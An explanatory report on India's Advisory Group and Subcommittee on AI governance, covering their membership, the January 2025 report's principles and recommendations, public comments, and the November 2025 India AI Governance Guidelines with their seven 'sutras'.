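# India's Advisory Group on an AI regulatory framework and its subcommittee on AI governance

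## How the Advisory Group and its subcommittee were set up

In 2023 the Government of India created an Advisory Group to develop an "AI for India-Specific Regulatory Framework". Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's Principal Scientific Adviser (PSA), chaired it. A smaller Subcommittee on AI Governance and Guidelines Development, formed under the Advisory Group on 9 November 2023, drafted the report that the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published for public comment in January 2025. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, chaired the Subcommittee. He then headed the Drafting Committee that wrote the India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025.

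India had no law devoted to AI when this work began, but general laws covered some of the issues. The Information Technology Act of 2000 governed online platforms, and India enacted the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023. The government wanted advice on whether such laws were enough for AI and, if not, what to add.

### The adviser and the ministry

Mohanty and Sahu (2024), in *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie India, write that the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser (PSA) advises the Prime Minister and the cabinet on science and technology. According to *Strengthening Science-Policy Interface*, an article on the PSA's website, the office informs decisions and lends scientific reasoning to particular policy choices. In the foreword to the office's magazine, *Vigyan Dhara* (2025), Sood mentions a concept note called "AI Regulation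 in India", in which his office called on the government to develop regulations, standards and ethical guidelines, which suggests that the office cannot issue regulations itself.

MeitY administers the Information Technology Act, under which the central government issues rules that bind companies. Ministers usually cite the Information Technology Rules of 2021 as an example. The government issued them in February 2021 after a public consultation, and amended them in October 2022 and April 2023. They require "intermediaries", a legal category that includes social media platforms, to act quickly to remove prohibited misinformation and deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video of real people). A platform that fails to do so loses its "safe harbour", the protection in section 79 of the Act from liability for what its users post, and then faces action or prosecution under other laws.

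The Advisory Group's recommendations were not binding, and the government, Parliament and regulators were free to ignore them. To make a recommendation binding, the government would have had to notify it as a rule under an existing Act, or Parliament would have had to pass a new Act. Regulators of particular sectors, such as the Reserve Bank of India for banking, could also have acted on it within their own fields.

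### A government of two minds

The government set up the Advisory Group while it was still undecided about regulating AI. In April 2023 it told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI or any regulation of its growth. But at about the same time, as Mohanty and Sahu point out, MeitY published a blueprint for a new Digital India Act that referred to regulating "high-risk AI systems". They attribute this to disagreement inside the government. MeitY favoured a light touch. A member of the Prime Minister's Economic Advisory Council had published a report in favour of "proactive regulatory intervention", and an official involved in AI policy told Mohanty and Sahu that MeitY was not doing enough about the risks. The government asked the PSA's office to consult the ministries and offer "strategic guidance" as a way to seek agreement before any legislation.

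In March 2024, four months after the Subcommittee was formed, MeitY issued an advisory that told companies to get the government's permission before deploying certain AI models in India. It also told them to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the spread of deepfakes, and to comply immediately. Inc42's news article *Advisory Group Constituted To Build AI Regulatory Framework* describes the 2024 advisory as an instruction to label models still under trial and keep unlawful content off platforms. The industry objected sharply, and the government soon withdrew the advisory and issued a new one. An anonymous official told Mohanty and Sahu that another agency had more influence on the first version than MeitY did. This is only one person's remark, but it fits the rest of their account, in which several parts of the government were trying to shape AI policy at once.

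By the end of April 2024, the official line on legislation had also changed. In *Artificial intelligence framework on the anvil, brainstorming begins*, Mishra reported for the newspaper Business Standard that the government expected to introduce a dedicated regulation or a comprehensive framework after that year's elections to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament. In the longer version carried by Rediff (2024), a government official said the "legislation" would focus on minimising harm to users. Within about a year, the government had gone from planning no law to letting officials talk as though one was coming, and the PSA's committee was working on the framework.

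### What the government asked the Advisory Group to do

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is the fullest public statement of the group's remit. It is a written answer that Jitin Prasada, the junior minister for electronics and IT, gave to the Lok Sabha on 31 July 2024. Prasada said the group's mandate was to promote innovation and to ensure "adequate guardrails" that protect ordinary citizens from misuse of AI and harm to users. He said its terms of reference included writing ethical guidelines suited to Indian conditions and promoting AI that is trustworthy, fair and inclusive.

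The terms that Prasada described concern ethical guidelines, although the group's title includes the word "regulatory". He did not mention a draft bill, draft rules or a deadline. The group was free to recommend legislation, but it could also fulfil those terms without proposing any binding duties.

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the cabinet minister for electronics and IT, described the Advisory Group's objective more broadly and vaguely on 6 December 2024. A member of the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, had asked him whether the government planned a law to regulate the use of AI, and if not, why not. In his reply, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Laws for Regulation of Use of AI* (2024), Vaishnaw did not say whether it did. He listed the 2021 rules, the data protection Act and the Advisory Group, whose objective he gave as addressing "all issues" in the development of a responsible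 AI framework. Prasada used much the same wording the following March in an answer from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (2025). The group had become part of the government's standard reply to questions about an AI law, and ministers did not have to commit themselves either way while it was still working.

Elsewhere in the government, innovation had much more money behind it than the other half of the Advisory Group's mandate. The government's main AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, was about building the technology. The cabinet approved this five-year programme of public investment in March 2024 at a cost of 10,371.92 crore rupees (a crore is ten million), or about $1.3 billion. *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a parliamentary report by the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, lists 20.46 crore of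 that, about 0.2 per cent, for the part of the programme called "Safe & Trusted AI". Rules cost less than computer chips, so this share is only a rough guide to the government's priorities.

### Who sat on it

Ministers Prasada and Vaishnaw both described the members as coming from government, industry and academia. IndiaAI, the government's AI portal, calls the group "multi-stakeholder" but mentions only representatives of the relevant ministries.

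Mishra reported in the press that two organisations had seats: Nasscom, the main association of India's technology industry, and the Indian Software Product Industry Round Table (iSPIRT), a think tank for makers of software products. He gave no source, writing only that "it has been learnt", and neither minister confirmed it in Parliament. The claim is still plausible, because iSPIRT has continued to work with Sood's office. The Free Press Journal's *'India Ready To Adopt Techno-Legal Approach To AI Governance'* reports that the office organised a roundtable with iSPIRT and Ravindran's research centre ahead of India's 2026 AI summit. The roundtable discussed the "techno-legal" approach, which means carrying out legal duties partly through the design of the technology.

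Only two members of the Advisory Group can be identified. Sood chaired it, and CeRAI's *Advisory Activities*, a page from the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, lists Ravindran as a member. None of these official or press accounts contains a full list, so it is impossible to say which ministries were represented, how many members came from companies, or whether anyone represented the people the guardrails were meant to protect.

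The last of these gaps, on civil society, matters most. The two members of Parliament who asked the July 2024 question wanted to know about the government's engagement with civil society organisations, as well as with industry and universities. In his reply, Prasada described the Advisory Group as including officials, industry and academics, but did not mention civil society. The word "including" leaves room for others, so civil society may still have taken part. But both outside organisations that Mishra named come from the software industry. Some civil society representatives whom Mohanty and Sahu consulted in 2024 wanted women, gig workers and other marginalised groups to have a larger place in the debate on AI regulation, because they expected badly used AI to harm these groups most.

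### When it began

Sources disagree on when the Advisory Group was created. Ravindran's slides date it to September 2023. The Independent Directors Databank (2025), a resource for company directors, states that the PSA formed the group in "late 2023" and that the Subcommittee followed under its guidance. A briefing by the US-India Strategic Partnership Forum (USISPF), a business association, gives the Advisory Group's date as 9 November 2023.

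The USISPF briefing probably gives the wrong date for the Advisory Group. Several other accounts give 9 November as the date for the Subcommittee, which the briefing leaves undated, so its writer seems to have confused the two events. The briefing's figures may be unreliable in general, since it also puts the IndiaAI Mission's budget at almost 12 million dollars, roughly a hundredth of the real sum. September is also more plausible because a parent body would normally exist before its subcommittee. However, the source for September is a member's slides, not a published government order.

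### The Subcommittee

The Subcommittee had a narrower job than the Advisory Group, and produced the text under the Group's guidance. CeRAI describes that job as analysing gaps and offering recommendations for a comprehensive framework to govern AI. In practice, this meant reviewing India's existing laws, identifying where they failed to deal with harms from AI, and proposing remedies. IndiaAI describes the work in similar terms and adds that the recommendations had to be "actionable".

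It is not entirely clear who created the Subcommittee. CeRAI states that MeitY constituted it on 9 November 2023, and so does the Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation that later commented on the report. Their wording is nearly identical, so they are not independent sources. Storyboard18, a business news site, reports that the Subcommittee was "formed under MeitY" as part of a larger initiative led by the PSA. Other accounts, including IndiaAI's, place it under the Advisory Group without saying who signed the order, which could suggest that the PSA created it. CeRAI's page lists the Subcommittee under the PSA's office but credits MeitY with creating it.

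Mohanty and Sahu's account is the one that fits all of this: MeitY convened the Subcommittee, and the Subcommittee reported to the PSA. The arrangement makes some sense, because the PSA's office could bring ministries together without being a rival regulator to any of them, while MeitY would have to carry out much of whatever came of the advice. But it made the report's ownership unclear. In the 2025 foreword to his office's magazine, Sood calls it the Advisory Group's report, but MeitY published it and collected the comments.

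These sources give even less information about the Subcommittee's members than about the Advisory Group's. They name only Ravindran and do not describe the others, even by type.

CeRAI's page lists the members of MeitY's committee on deepfakes directly before its entry for the Subcommittee, but the two are separate bodies. The deepfake committee consists of three MeitY officials, the director of the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre, a lawyer, Ravindran, and one representative each from the state computing centre C-DAC, the Data Security Council of India and the university Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham. It arose from litigation. On 21 November 2024, a court ordered the government to name its nominees within a week and asked for a report within three months if possible. Two weeks later, Vaishnaw listed the committee separately from the Advisory Group in an answer to the Rajya Sabha. The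 government's public descriptions of the Subcommittee include neither a list of members nor a timetable.

### Balaraman Ravindran

Ravindran heads IIT Madras's department of data science and AI and the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI), which studies both policy and technology. For *Indian MPs are also curious about AI*, CeRAI researchers tracked the questions members of Parliament ask ministers about AI and found some 80 to 100 in the winter session of 2024 alone, on subjects from deepfakes and privacy to jobs.

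He had also chaired the PSA's task force on cybersecurity for AI, which Sood's predecessor, K. VijayRaghavan, initiated and which produced a report on the research and skills India needed in the field. Besides the deepfake committee, he joined the Reserve Bank's committee on the responsible use of AI in finance, which was to recommend a framework for banks and other financial firms.

The Subcommittee's chair also sat on the Advisory Group, which guided the Subcommittee's work. This made the two bodies easier to coordinate, but it also made the Advisory Group a less independent check on the draft than a wholly separate panel would have been. How much that mattered depends on how closely the other members read what the Subcommittee sent them, and the public accounts of the two bodies' work include no minutes from either.

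## What the subcommittee recommended in January 2025

MeitY gave the Subcommittee six weeks to produce a first draft of its gap analysis and recommendations, including recommendations on self-assessment. The Delhi High Court's 2024 order in the deepfake litigation, *Chaitanya Rohilla versus Union of India*, reproduces the ministry's instructions and lists the members of both groups, whom ministers did not name in their answers to Parliament. Ravindran served on the Subcommittee with Sharad Sharma of iSPIRT, Debjani Ghosh of Nasscom, the lawyer Hitesh Jain and two MeitY officials. Six of the Advisory Group's nine members held government posts. Neither list includes anyone from a consumer or civil rights organisation, although both chairs could invite other experts. The Advisory Group had passed its report to the government by November 2024, and MeitY published the Subcommittee's report on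 6 January 2025.

### The principles

The January 2025 report opens with principles for anyone who builds, deploys or governs AI. Rishikaa and Singh (2025), in *MeitY has issued a Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development*, a summary for the law firm Saikrishna & Associates, list eight:

- Transparency: users should get enough information to understand the AI system they are dealing with.
- Accountability: developers and deployers should take responsibility for how their systems work and what comes out of them.
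- Safety, reliability and robustness: systems should withstand errors and misuse, under regular monitoring.
- Privacy and security: systems should comply with data protection law.
- Fairness and non-discrimination: systems should be inclusive and should not perpetuate prejudice.
- Human-centred values and "do no harm": people should oversee AI systems, which should respect the rule of law and do as little damage to society as possible.
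- Inclusive and sustainable innovation: AI should benefit everyone and serve the United Nations' development goals.
- Digital by design governance: governments should use digital technology to regulate AI and check compliance.

Mondaq's *AI Governance Guidelines* describes the Subcommittee's recommendations as drawing largely on the principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019. The Subcommittee asked for "meaningful information" about AI systems, a phrase that also appears in the OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*. According to the Internet Governance Project's *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025), the Subcommittee also wanted to be consistent with Nasscom and with NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank.

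"Digital by design governance" has no counterpart among the OECD's principles. It is about how governments should regulate, while the other seven principles on the subcommittee's list are about how AI systems and their makers should behave. That may be why the report's conclusion refers to "seven principles" when the list has eight.

The Subcommittee put harm mitigation above all of these and wanted it to be "the core regulatory principle", according to Storyboard18's *Govt panel report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). It argued that regulation burdens everyone, so "the risk of harm has to be real and specific" before a rule is worth having. It counted unclear law as a source of harm too, since people may not innovate when they don't know what is legal. Whether to regulate the technology or only particular applications would depend on the same test, and the answer could change over time.

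This means that anyone who wants a new rule has to show that it is needed. But India had no national record of AI harms to use as evidence, and the Subcommittee's most concrete proposal was to create one.

### Three ways of applying them

The Subcommittee wanted regulators to follow an AI system through its whole life cycle. Mondaq's *Report on AI Governance Guidelines* describes the stages as development (design, training and testing), deployment (putting the system to work) and diffusion (the long-term effects once many sectors have adopted it). The Centre for Internet & Society found no major publication on the AI life cycle that used this set of terms. The OECD's version ends with operating and monitoring the system. The diffusion stage adds harms that no single deployment would reveal. For example, a customer turned down by one bank's biased credit model can go to another bank, but may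 not be able to borrow at all if every bank buys the same model.

The subcommittee also wanted regulators to look together at all the actors around a system. It named five: data principals (the people the data describes), data providers, developers, deployers and end-users. Developers include those who build models, and deployers include those who build apps on top of them. A regulator that looks only at developers may miss a deployer who uses a sound model for an unsuitable purpose. Looking at all the actors together was also meant to clarify who is responsible, and liable, for what. The roles can overlap, as the Centre for Internet & Society pointed out. For example, a government department may supply the data and also build, deploy and use the system.

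The Subcommittee's third method, the techno-legal approach, would add technology to the law. The Subcommittee reasoned that regulators could no longer oversee so many models, applications and users through "command and control", in which the state issues orders and checks that people obey. Under the scheme as Mondaq describes it, each participant would receive a digital identity that nobody can alter. The system would log activities under these identities, so after a harm an investigator could trace the output back to the app and the model and establish a "liability chain". The Subcommittee borrowed the idea from MeitY's Electronic Consent Framework, in which a "consent artefact" is a machine-readable record of what data a person has agreed to share. Other software could check AI systems for bias or harmful output as they run.

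The same tools could help the state to trace people. Developers and deployers would help to trace unlawful information after a valid government request, for purposes such as investigating crimes and security incidents. *Submission of Comments from Public on the Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), a consultation response by NLIU Bhopal's Cell for Law and Technology, a law school group, credits the Subcommittee with recognising that such tools affect fundamental rights. As a safeguard, the Subcommittee proposed periodic reviews of the tools' security, accuracy, fairness and compliance with rights such as free speech and privacy. This is a fairly weak safeguard, because the police can use an identity to find a critic of the government as well as a fraudster, and a periodic review would detect the misuse only after it had happened.

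Commentators disagreed about how heavily the recommendations would regulate AI. The USISPF's *Brifer on MeitYs Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) calls the approach light-touch. But Sridhar (2025), in *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report*, thought that several recommendations might depart from the "looser" regulation people expected if the government implemented them. Both readings are reasonable, because the Subcommittee asked for few new legal duties, but a working system of permanent identities and traceable content would be a large amount of regulation, whatever its legal form.

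### What existing law covered

The gap analysis starts from the view that India should enforce the laws it has before it writes new ones.

The Subcommittee thought existing law was sufficient to deal with deepfakes. It cited the Information Technology Act, the general criminal code and the law against sexual offences involving children, which together allow the authorities to remove malicious deepfakes and prosecute the people who make and spread them. It thought the authorities lacked the technology to find and remove a deepfake before it did serious harm. Rishikaa and Singh report that it suggested unique, unalterable identifiers for the different participants, and watermarks throughout the life cycle.

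MeitY was already funding detection research. It told the Delhi High Court that it had put about 4.8 million rupees into a project to detect fake speech, due to end in December 2024. A state computing centre had built an offline desktop program called FakeCheck and given it to selected law enforcement agencies to test. These were still prototypes, so the Subcommittee had good reason to treat detection as the weak point.

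Its view of cybersecurity was similar. India had rules and directions from CERT-In, the national computer emergency response team, 2013 rules on critical infrastructure, the data protection Act (not yet in force) and requirements for particular sectors. The Subcommittee wanted to strengthen how this framework applies to AI. One reason was that AI lets people without technical training carry out sophisticated attacks that are already offences.

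The Subcommittee doubted that the law was clear on copyright. Training a model usually involves copying the works in its training data, and the Copyright Act of 1957 gives the copyright owner the exclusive right to copy them. The Act has an exception for private use, including research, but the Subcommittee called it "extremely narrow" in a passage quoted by the Centre for Internet & Society. The Subcommittee read the exception as covering only research for personal or private use that is not for profit and does not compete with the original work. This excludes commercial research and even research by non-profit institutions. An Indian university or company that trained a model on copyrighted books without permission would therefore probably infringe copyright. The Centre disputed this and called the presumption of infringement premature.

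The second copyright question was how much a person must contribute to something an AI system generated before the law treats that person as its author. The Subcommittee answered neither question and asked the public to suggest guardrails. The government formed a separate committee on the subject in April 2025. That committee's first working paper came out in December, according to the European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025).

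Indian law already prohibits some kinds of discrimination, such as gender discrimination, and the Internet Governance Project argued that a victim could use that law against an AI system. The Subcommittee pointed out that people may not recognise the discrimination and, if they do, may struggle to prove intent. For example, a woman whose loan application is rejected by a lender's software cannot see how it treated similar men, and it is not obvious whose intent she would have to prove. The Subcommittee left open whether current law is adequate. It limited its concern to biases that are "legally or socially prohibited", but did not define "socially prohibited".

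Several other subjects needed a policy decision first, including competition law, safe harbour and a definition of AI, which the Subcommittee chose not to supply. Safe harbour protects companies that carry other people's content without selecting or changing it. Companies that provide or deploy AI often select or modify content, so in the Subcommittee's view they could not claim safe harbour by default. The Hindustan Times' *Government panel suggests AI incident* (2025) adds that this was an observation, not a recommendation. If courts took the same view, it could matter more to AI companies than most of the Subcommittee's recommendations.

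In all these fields, nobody could reliably trace the data, models and actors behind an AI system, which made it hard to assign responsibility. Each regulator was also looking at AI within its own sector. The Subcommittee accepted that sectors need specialists, but thought that separate efforts would leave gaps between them.

### A committee and its secretariat

To address the division among regulators, the Subcommittee recommended a whole-of-government approach. Ministries and regulators would keep their own powers and coordinate through a permanent Inter-Ministerial AI Coordination Committee, also called a Governance Group. MeitY and the PSA would set it up, and the PSA could head it. Vision IAS's *An advisory group under IndiaAI Mission releases report on AI governance guidelines* (2025) lists MeitY, NITI Aayog, the Reserve Bank and the securities regulator SEBI among the committee's official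 members. Experts from industry and academia would also join.

The committee would meet regularly to agree on a common roadmap, issue joint guidance, propose ways to strengthen the law and promote self-regulation. Storyboard18 reports that it would also encourage the creation of Indian datasets for testing whether models are fair, and seek "adequate visibility" of AI systems from private companies that do not currently deal with any regulator.

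It is hard to see how the committee would have done the second of these. The Subcommittee called for an "empowered mechanism" but advised against giving the committee or its secretariat a statutory basis at that stage, because the decision needed more analysis of gaps and unintended outcomes. Without a statute, the committee could not have ordered a private company to disclose anything. It would have had to ask, or to persuade a member with legal powers, such as the Reserve Bank, to use them. A software company outside the regulated sectors could have declined the committee's request.

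A Technical Secretariat inside MeitY would do the daily work. It would map who builds and uses AI in India, follow new developments, assess risks, develop standards and metrics, and tell the committee where regulation fell short. The Subcommittee proposed to staff it with MeitY officials, people on loan from other departments, outside recruits, young professionals and consultants. USISPF thought the ministry lacked the capacity for the work and needed the outside staff. The Secretariat would also run the incident database and negotiate with industry, so most of the scheme depended on how well the ministry staffed it.

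### The incident database

The AI incident database was meant to supply the evidence that the harm test requires. NITI Aayog had recommended something similar in 2021. The Subcommittee defined incidents broadly, to include cyberattacks as well as malfunctions, discriminatory results, privacy violations, physical safety problems and "unexpected emergent behaviour", meaning behaviour that nobody designed or foresaw. The Secretariat would collect reports, look for patterns and use them to prevent similar incidents.

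The Subcommittee wanted to encourage reporting rather than punish those who report. Its protocols would keep reports confidential and focus on "harm mitigation, not fault finding", as quoted in the Hindustan Times. This reasoning is sound, because a company that expects a fine for reporting a failure has a reason to hide it. But confidentiality alone gives a company little reason to report, since it faces no penalty for staying silent. The draft data protection rules of the same month instead required organisations to notify a national board and the people affected of any breach of personal data.

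According to the Hindustan Times, public bodies that use AI would at first have to report incidents, while private companies would only be "encouraged" to. The Centre for Internet & Society describes the public-sector part more loosely, as an emphasis on receiving reports from those bodies. Either way, the early entries would have come mainly from government departments, while many of the systems that worried the Subcommittee belonged to private companies. If the database held few private incidents, the Secretariat would have had trouble telling whether few had happened or companies had reported few of them.

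*AI Incident Reporting*, a paper from Ravindran's Centre for Responsible AI, proposes a design for such a database. It also discusses questions a working database would have to settle, such as how an organisation recognises an incident and who is responsible for managing it.

### Commitments, technical measures and legislation

The Secretariat would also ask companies for voluntary commitments on transparency. According to Rishikaa and Singh and the Hindustan Times, these might include disclosing a system's intended purpose, publishing regular transparency reports, testing data quality and robustness, peer review by outside experts, and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Highly capable or widely used systems would have a set of baseline commitments, and the details could differ between sectors. The Subcommittee proposed no penalty for a company that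 refused to sign or broke its commitments. It also extended the idea of transparency to government, with law enforcement as its example.

The Subcommittee was enthusiastic about the techno-legal approach but cautious about specific technical measures. It asked the Secretariat to examine whether watermarking, labelling and fact-checking tools were suitable for risks such as deepfakes, but did not recommend making watermarks compulsory. That caution was sensible, because a watermark helps only if the maker of the AI tool adds it and nobody removes it. The Internet Governance Project doubted that such technical measures could deal with bias, misuse or gaps in accountability.

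The last recommendation was the only one aimed directly at new legislation. A sub-group would work with MeitY on measures for the proposed Digital India Act, which was meant to replace the Information Technology Act. It would look at regulators' technical capacity, how people complain and get redress, and a digital system for settling disputes. The Act could have turned voluntary arrangements into legal duties, but Rishikaa and Singh had seen no significant progress on it since the consultation meetings of March and May 2023. In the month the report came out, MeitY's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, said the ministry was in no hurry to take the Act forward.

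### An illustration: a deepfake used for fraud

The following case is invented. A fraudster uses a face- and voice-cloning app to make a fake video of a well-known banker recommending an investment scheme, and posts it on a social media platform. A retired teacher believes it and transfers her savings.

The fraudster is clearly liable under Section 66D of the Information Technology Act, which punishes cheating by impersonation through a computer, and under the criminal code's general provisions on cheating. The platform must act quickly against the video under the 2021 rules or lose its safe harbour. The app's maker, as the deployer, could not assume that safe harbour protects it, because its software produced the video. The liability of the developer that trained the underlying model is the least certain. The Subcommittee wanted responsibility shared along the chain, but it did not set out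 how much blame, if any, a developer should bear for the actions of its customer's customer.

If the app had marked the video as synthetic and attached an identifier, the platform could have detected the mark and labelled or blocked the video before the teacher saw it. The police could then have sent the app's maker a valid request and traced the account. Under the January 2025 proposals, this depended on the developer and deployer choosing to add the marks and the platform choosing to look for them. (Mondaq's *India's AI Governance Regime* and ThePrint's *'Tech-agnostic' but stricter* report that MeitY amended the 2021 rules in February 2026 to tighten the duties on synthetic media.) A fraudster who ran a freely downloadable model on a home computer could have avoided both the mark and the account. The police would then have needed a detection tool like FakeCheck and other evidence, such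 as the bank transfer.

The case might never have reached the incident database, because the proposed duty to report fell on public bodies that use AI, and the developer, deployer and platform in this case are all private companies. If one of them volunteered a report, the Secretariat would record how the fraud worked without assigning fault. After enough similar reports, it could alert the coordination committee, and the Reserve Bank could use its own powers to make banks delay or check suspicious transfers. That might protect others from the same fraud, but the teacher would still have to go to the police and the courts to get her money back.

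## How public comments and a new committee changed the proposals

MeitY initially gave the public three weeks, until 27 January, to comment on the January 2025 report. People who wanted to respond asked for more time, and the ministry gave them another month, as Nagar (2025) reported in *MeitY extends deadline for public comments*. The consultation closed on 27 February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology closes consultation*.

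The number of responses is unclear. In an annexure to the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, Ravindran's Drafting Committee counted more than 2,500 submissions from government bodies, universities, think tanks, industry associations, companies and individuals. Storyboard18 had earlier reported MeitY's figure as "over 100 suggestions". One submission usually contains several suggestions, so there should be more suggestions than submissions. The ministry may have been giving an early or partial count, but nobody has explained the gap.

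The Guidelines do not include or summarise the submissions, and the committee did not say which comments it had accepted. Some organisations published their own. SFLC.in's *Recommendations on Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* opens by recognising the government's effort to start a discussion. Access Now's *Comments on the AI Governance Guidelines Report 2025* (2025) begins by calling for a proactive approach to governing AI. The Internet Freedom Foundation (2025) wanted India's approach to be "constitutionally anchored". These three are digital rights groups, and submissions like theirs are weak evidence of what companies and government departments wrote. Where the final text matches a comment, the committee may have made the change for other reasons.

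### The Drafting Committee

MeitY formed the Drafting Committee in July 2025. Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025), the official launch announcement, quotes Abhishek Singh, the MeitY official who runs the IndiaAI Mission, as saying that the committee's purpose was to review the public's comments and refine the guidelines.

Ravindran chaired the committee, and five of the other ten members were officials: Singh, Kavita Bhatia and Abhishek Aggarwal of MeitY, Shreeppriya Gopalakrishnan of IndiaAI, and Avinash Agarwal of the Department of Telecommunications. Debjani Ghosh, who had represented Nasscom on the Subcommittee, was now a fellow at NITI Aayog, as was Amlan Mohanty, co-author of the Carnegie India paper on the government's divided views about AI regulation. Rahul Matthan is a partner at the law firm Trilegal, and Sharad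 Sharma co-founded iSPIRT. The Guidelines describe the last member, Kalika Bali, as an adviser to IndiaAI, while the launch announcement describes her as a researcher at Microsoft Research India.

At least three members of the new committee, Ravindran, Ghosh and Sharma, had also sat on the Subcommittee, so they were judging criticism of their own report. Again, no member came from a consumer or civil rights organisation.

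The annexure gives the same five terms of reference for both bodies:

- to recommend a framework that promotes innovation and adoption while mitigating risks to individuals and society
- to justify India's approach by local factors
- to create a foundation of trust for the long-term growth of the digital ecosystem
- to write practical guidelines for industry that promote "ease of doing business" and help Indian firms compete
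- to give sector regulators principles for making decisions.

Risks to individuals appear in the first of these, but rights and redress do not appear in any.

In its notes, the committee cited work by its own members, including Mohanty's on self-regulation, Matthan's on techno-legal regulation and a forthcoming paper by Ravindran on incident reporting. This is normal for a panel of specialists, but it makes the members' existing views easier to trace in the text than the public's comments.

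The Guidelines, like the January report, were not binding. A week after the launch, Matthan (2025) stressed in *India's guidelines on AI governance will aid innovation* that the Guidelines were the committee's recommendations and that the government would decide what to do with them.

### Seven "sutras" in place of eight principles

The Drafting Committee replaced the Subcommittee's eight principles with seven "sutras", a Sanskrit word for short guiding rules. It adapted them from a report on AI in finance that a Reserve Bank of India committee, of which Ravindran was a member, published in August 2025. The Guidelines define them as follows:

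- Trust is the foundation: without trust, innovation and adoption will stagnate.
- People first: humans should, as far as possible, have final control over AI systems.
- Innovation over restraint: regulators should encourage adoption and, other things being equal, prefer responsible innovation to caution.
- Fairness and equity: systems should not discriminate, including against marginalised communities.
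- Accountability: responsibility should depend on an organisation's function, the risk of harm and the care it was expected to take.
- Understandable by design: users and regulators should get clear explanations, as far as is technically feasible.
- Safety, resilience and sustainability: systems should detect anomalies, withstand shocks and use resources efficiently.

Much of this repeats the January list, but privacy is no longer a separate principle. "Digital by design governance" is also missing, although the techno-legal approach behind it remains elsewhere in the text. "Do no harm" is no longer on the list either, even though Sood said at the launch that it was the guiding principle that defined the spirit of the framework.

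The most disputed addition is the sutra "innovation over restraint". The Subcommittee had wanted harm mitigation to be the core principle of regulation. A news report carried by LexisNexis found that the new text put less emphasis on minimising risk and removed much of the groundwork by NITI Aayog and the OECD. Ravindran told its reporter that the committee had avoided the word "regulation" because it did not want to be seen as throttling adoption. The Wire's *Green Light for AI, Orange for Rights* criticises the sutra for putting speed of deployment ahead of precaution and rights.

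The sutra's wording is milder than its title. The committee wrote that "all other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint", which makes the sutra a tie-breaker. A regulator with good evidence of harm could still act, but in the hard cases, where nobody yet knows how large the harm will be, the sutra favours going ahead. The January report had already recommended regulating only where there was a "real and specific" risk, so the change is partly one of emphasis.

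Two submissions had criticised the January principles for different reasons. Dadhich, Piotti and colleagues wrote *Comments Submitted on the 'Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development'* for the law school of Dhirubhai Ambani University in Gujarat and the Swiss consultancy RegHorizon. They objected that the Subcommittee had borrowed principles from rich countries, and urged India to write its own for the Global South. The sutras come from an Indian institution, although most of their content is similar to the OECD's principles. The Internet Governance Project saw little value in any general principles without evidence about the problems of particular applications, but the final text still starts from general principles.

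### Who should coordinate and advise

The Subcommittee had proposed a Technical Secretariat inside MeitY to do the daily work. Dadhich and colleagues warned of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests it is supposed to supervise. They expected a secretariat under government control to favour the government's own AI projects or those of the biggest companies. They thought the data protection Act increased this danger because it puts strict duties on private firms but gives state bodies wide exemptions. They proposed an independent body to oversee the Secretariat, with members from universities, civil society, industry and the legislature.

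The Centre for Internet & Society was more worried about industry influence. In its submission, *Comments and recommendations to the Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (Mohandas, Sengupta and Sinha, 2025), it asked for a cap on the share of industry experts in the Secretariat, full disclosure of the experts' affiliations, seats for civil society and safeguards for officials' autonomy.

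The Guidelines replace the Technical Secretariat with a Technology and Policy Expert Committee, which MeitY would appoint, and the AI Safety Institute, part of MeitY's IndiaAI Mission, which would do the technical work. The Drafting Committee proposed no independent oversight, cap or disclosure rule, so the concern about capture applies to these bodies as much as to the Secretariat.

Dadhich and colleagues also wanted people from universities, industry and civil society on the coordinating committee, and suggested inviting states with a good record in AI. The January report had partly provided for this by suggesting non-official members who could represent developers, deployers, data providers, end-users and the people whose data the systems use. But the Drafting Committee's illustrative list of members for the AI Governance Group, under the PSA, includes only ministries, regulators and government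 advisory bodies.

In *India Needs a Specialized Cadre for Truly Effective AI Governance*, published in the newspaper Mint, Garg and Sharan (2025) objected to the whole design as too centralised. They argued that a central committee with a secretariat could not handle the detail of sector regulation or public procurement, and wanted sector experts placed throughout government institutions. The Drafting Committee kept a central group to coordinate policy and left enforcement with sector regulators, as the Subcommittee had. It also recommended training officials to manage AI purchases, which would help with procurement but falls well short of creating a specialised cadre.

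### Voluntary measures and people's rights

Sridhar thought that some of the January recommendations went beyond light-touch regulation, but she expected the voluntary commitments to dilute them. She argued that self-regulation depends on the goodwill of technology companies, gives citizens no effective rights and removes decisions from democratic control. She could not tell whether the Subcommittee wanted a statute to enforce its focus on harm.

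The Centre for Internet & Society pointed out that the Subcommittee had named individuals as actors in the AI ecosystem but discussed mainly responsibilities and liabilities. It asked for individuals' rights and means of redress to be covered too. It also proposed audits, and offered some evidence that organisations could manage them. In its 2024 survey on AI in healthcare, 77 per cent of healthcare institutions and 64 per cent of technology companies reported auditing or evaluating their data privacy and security measures. The figures are self-reported, and checking data security is easier than checking whether a diagnostic model is biased.

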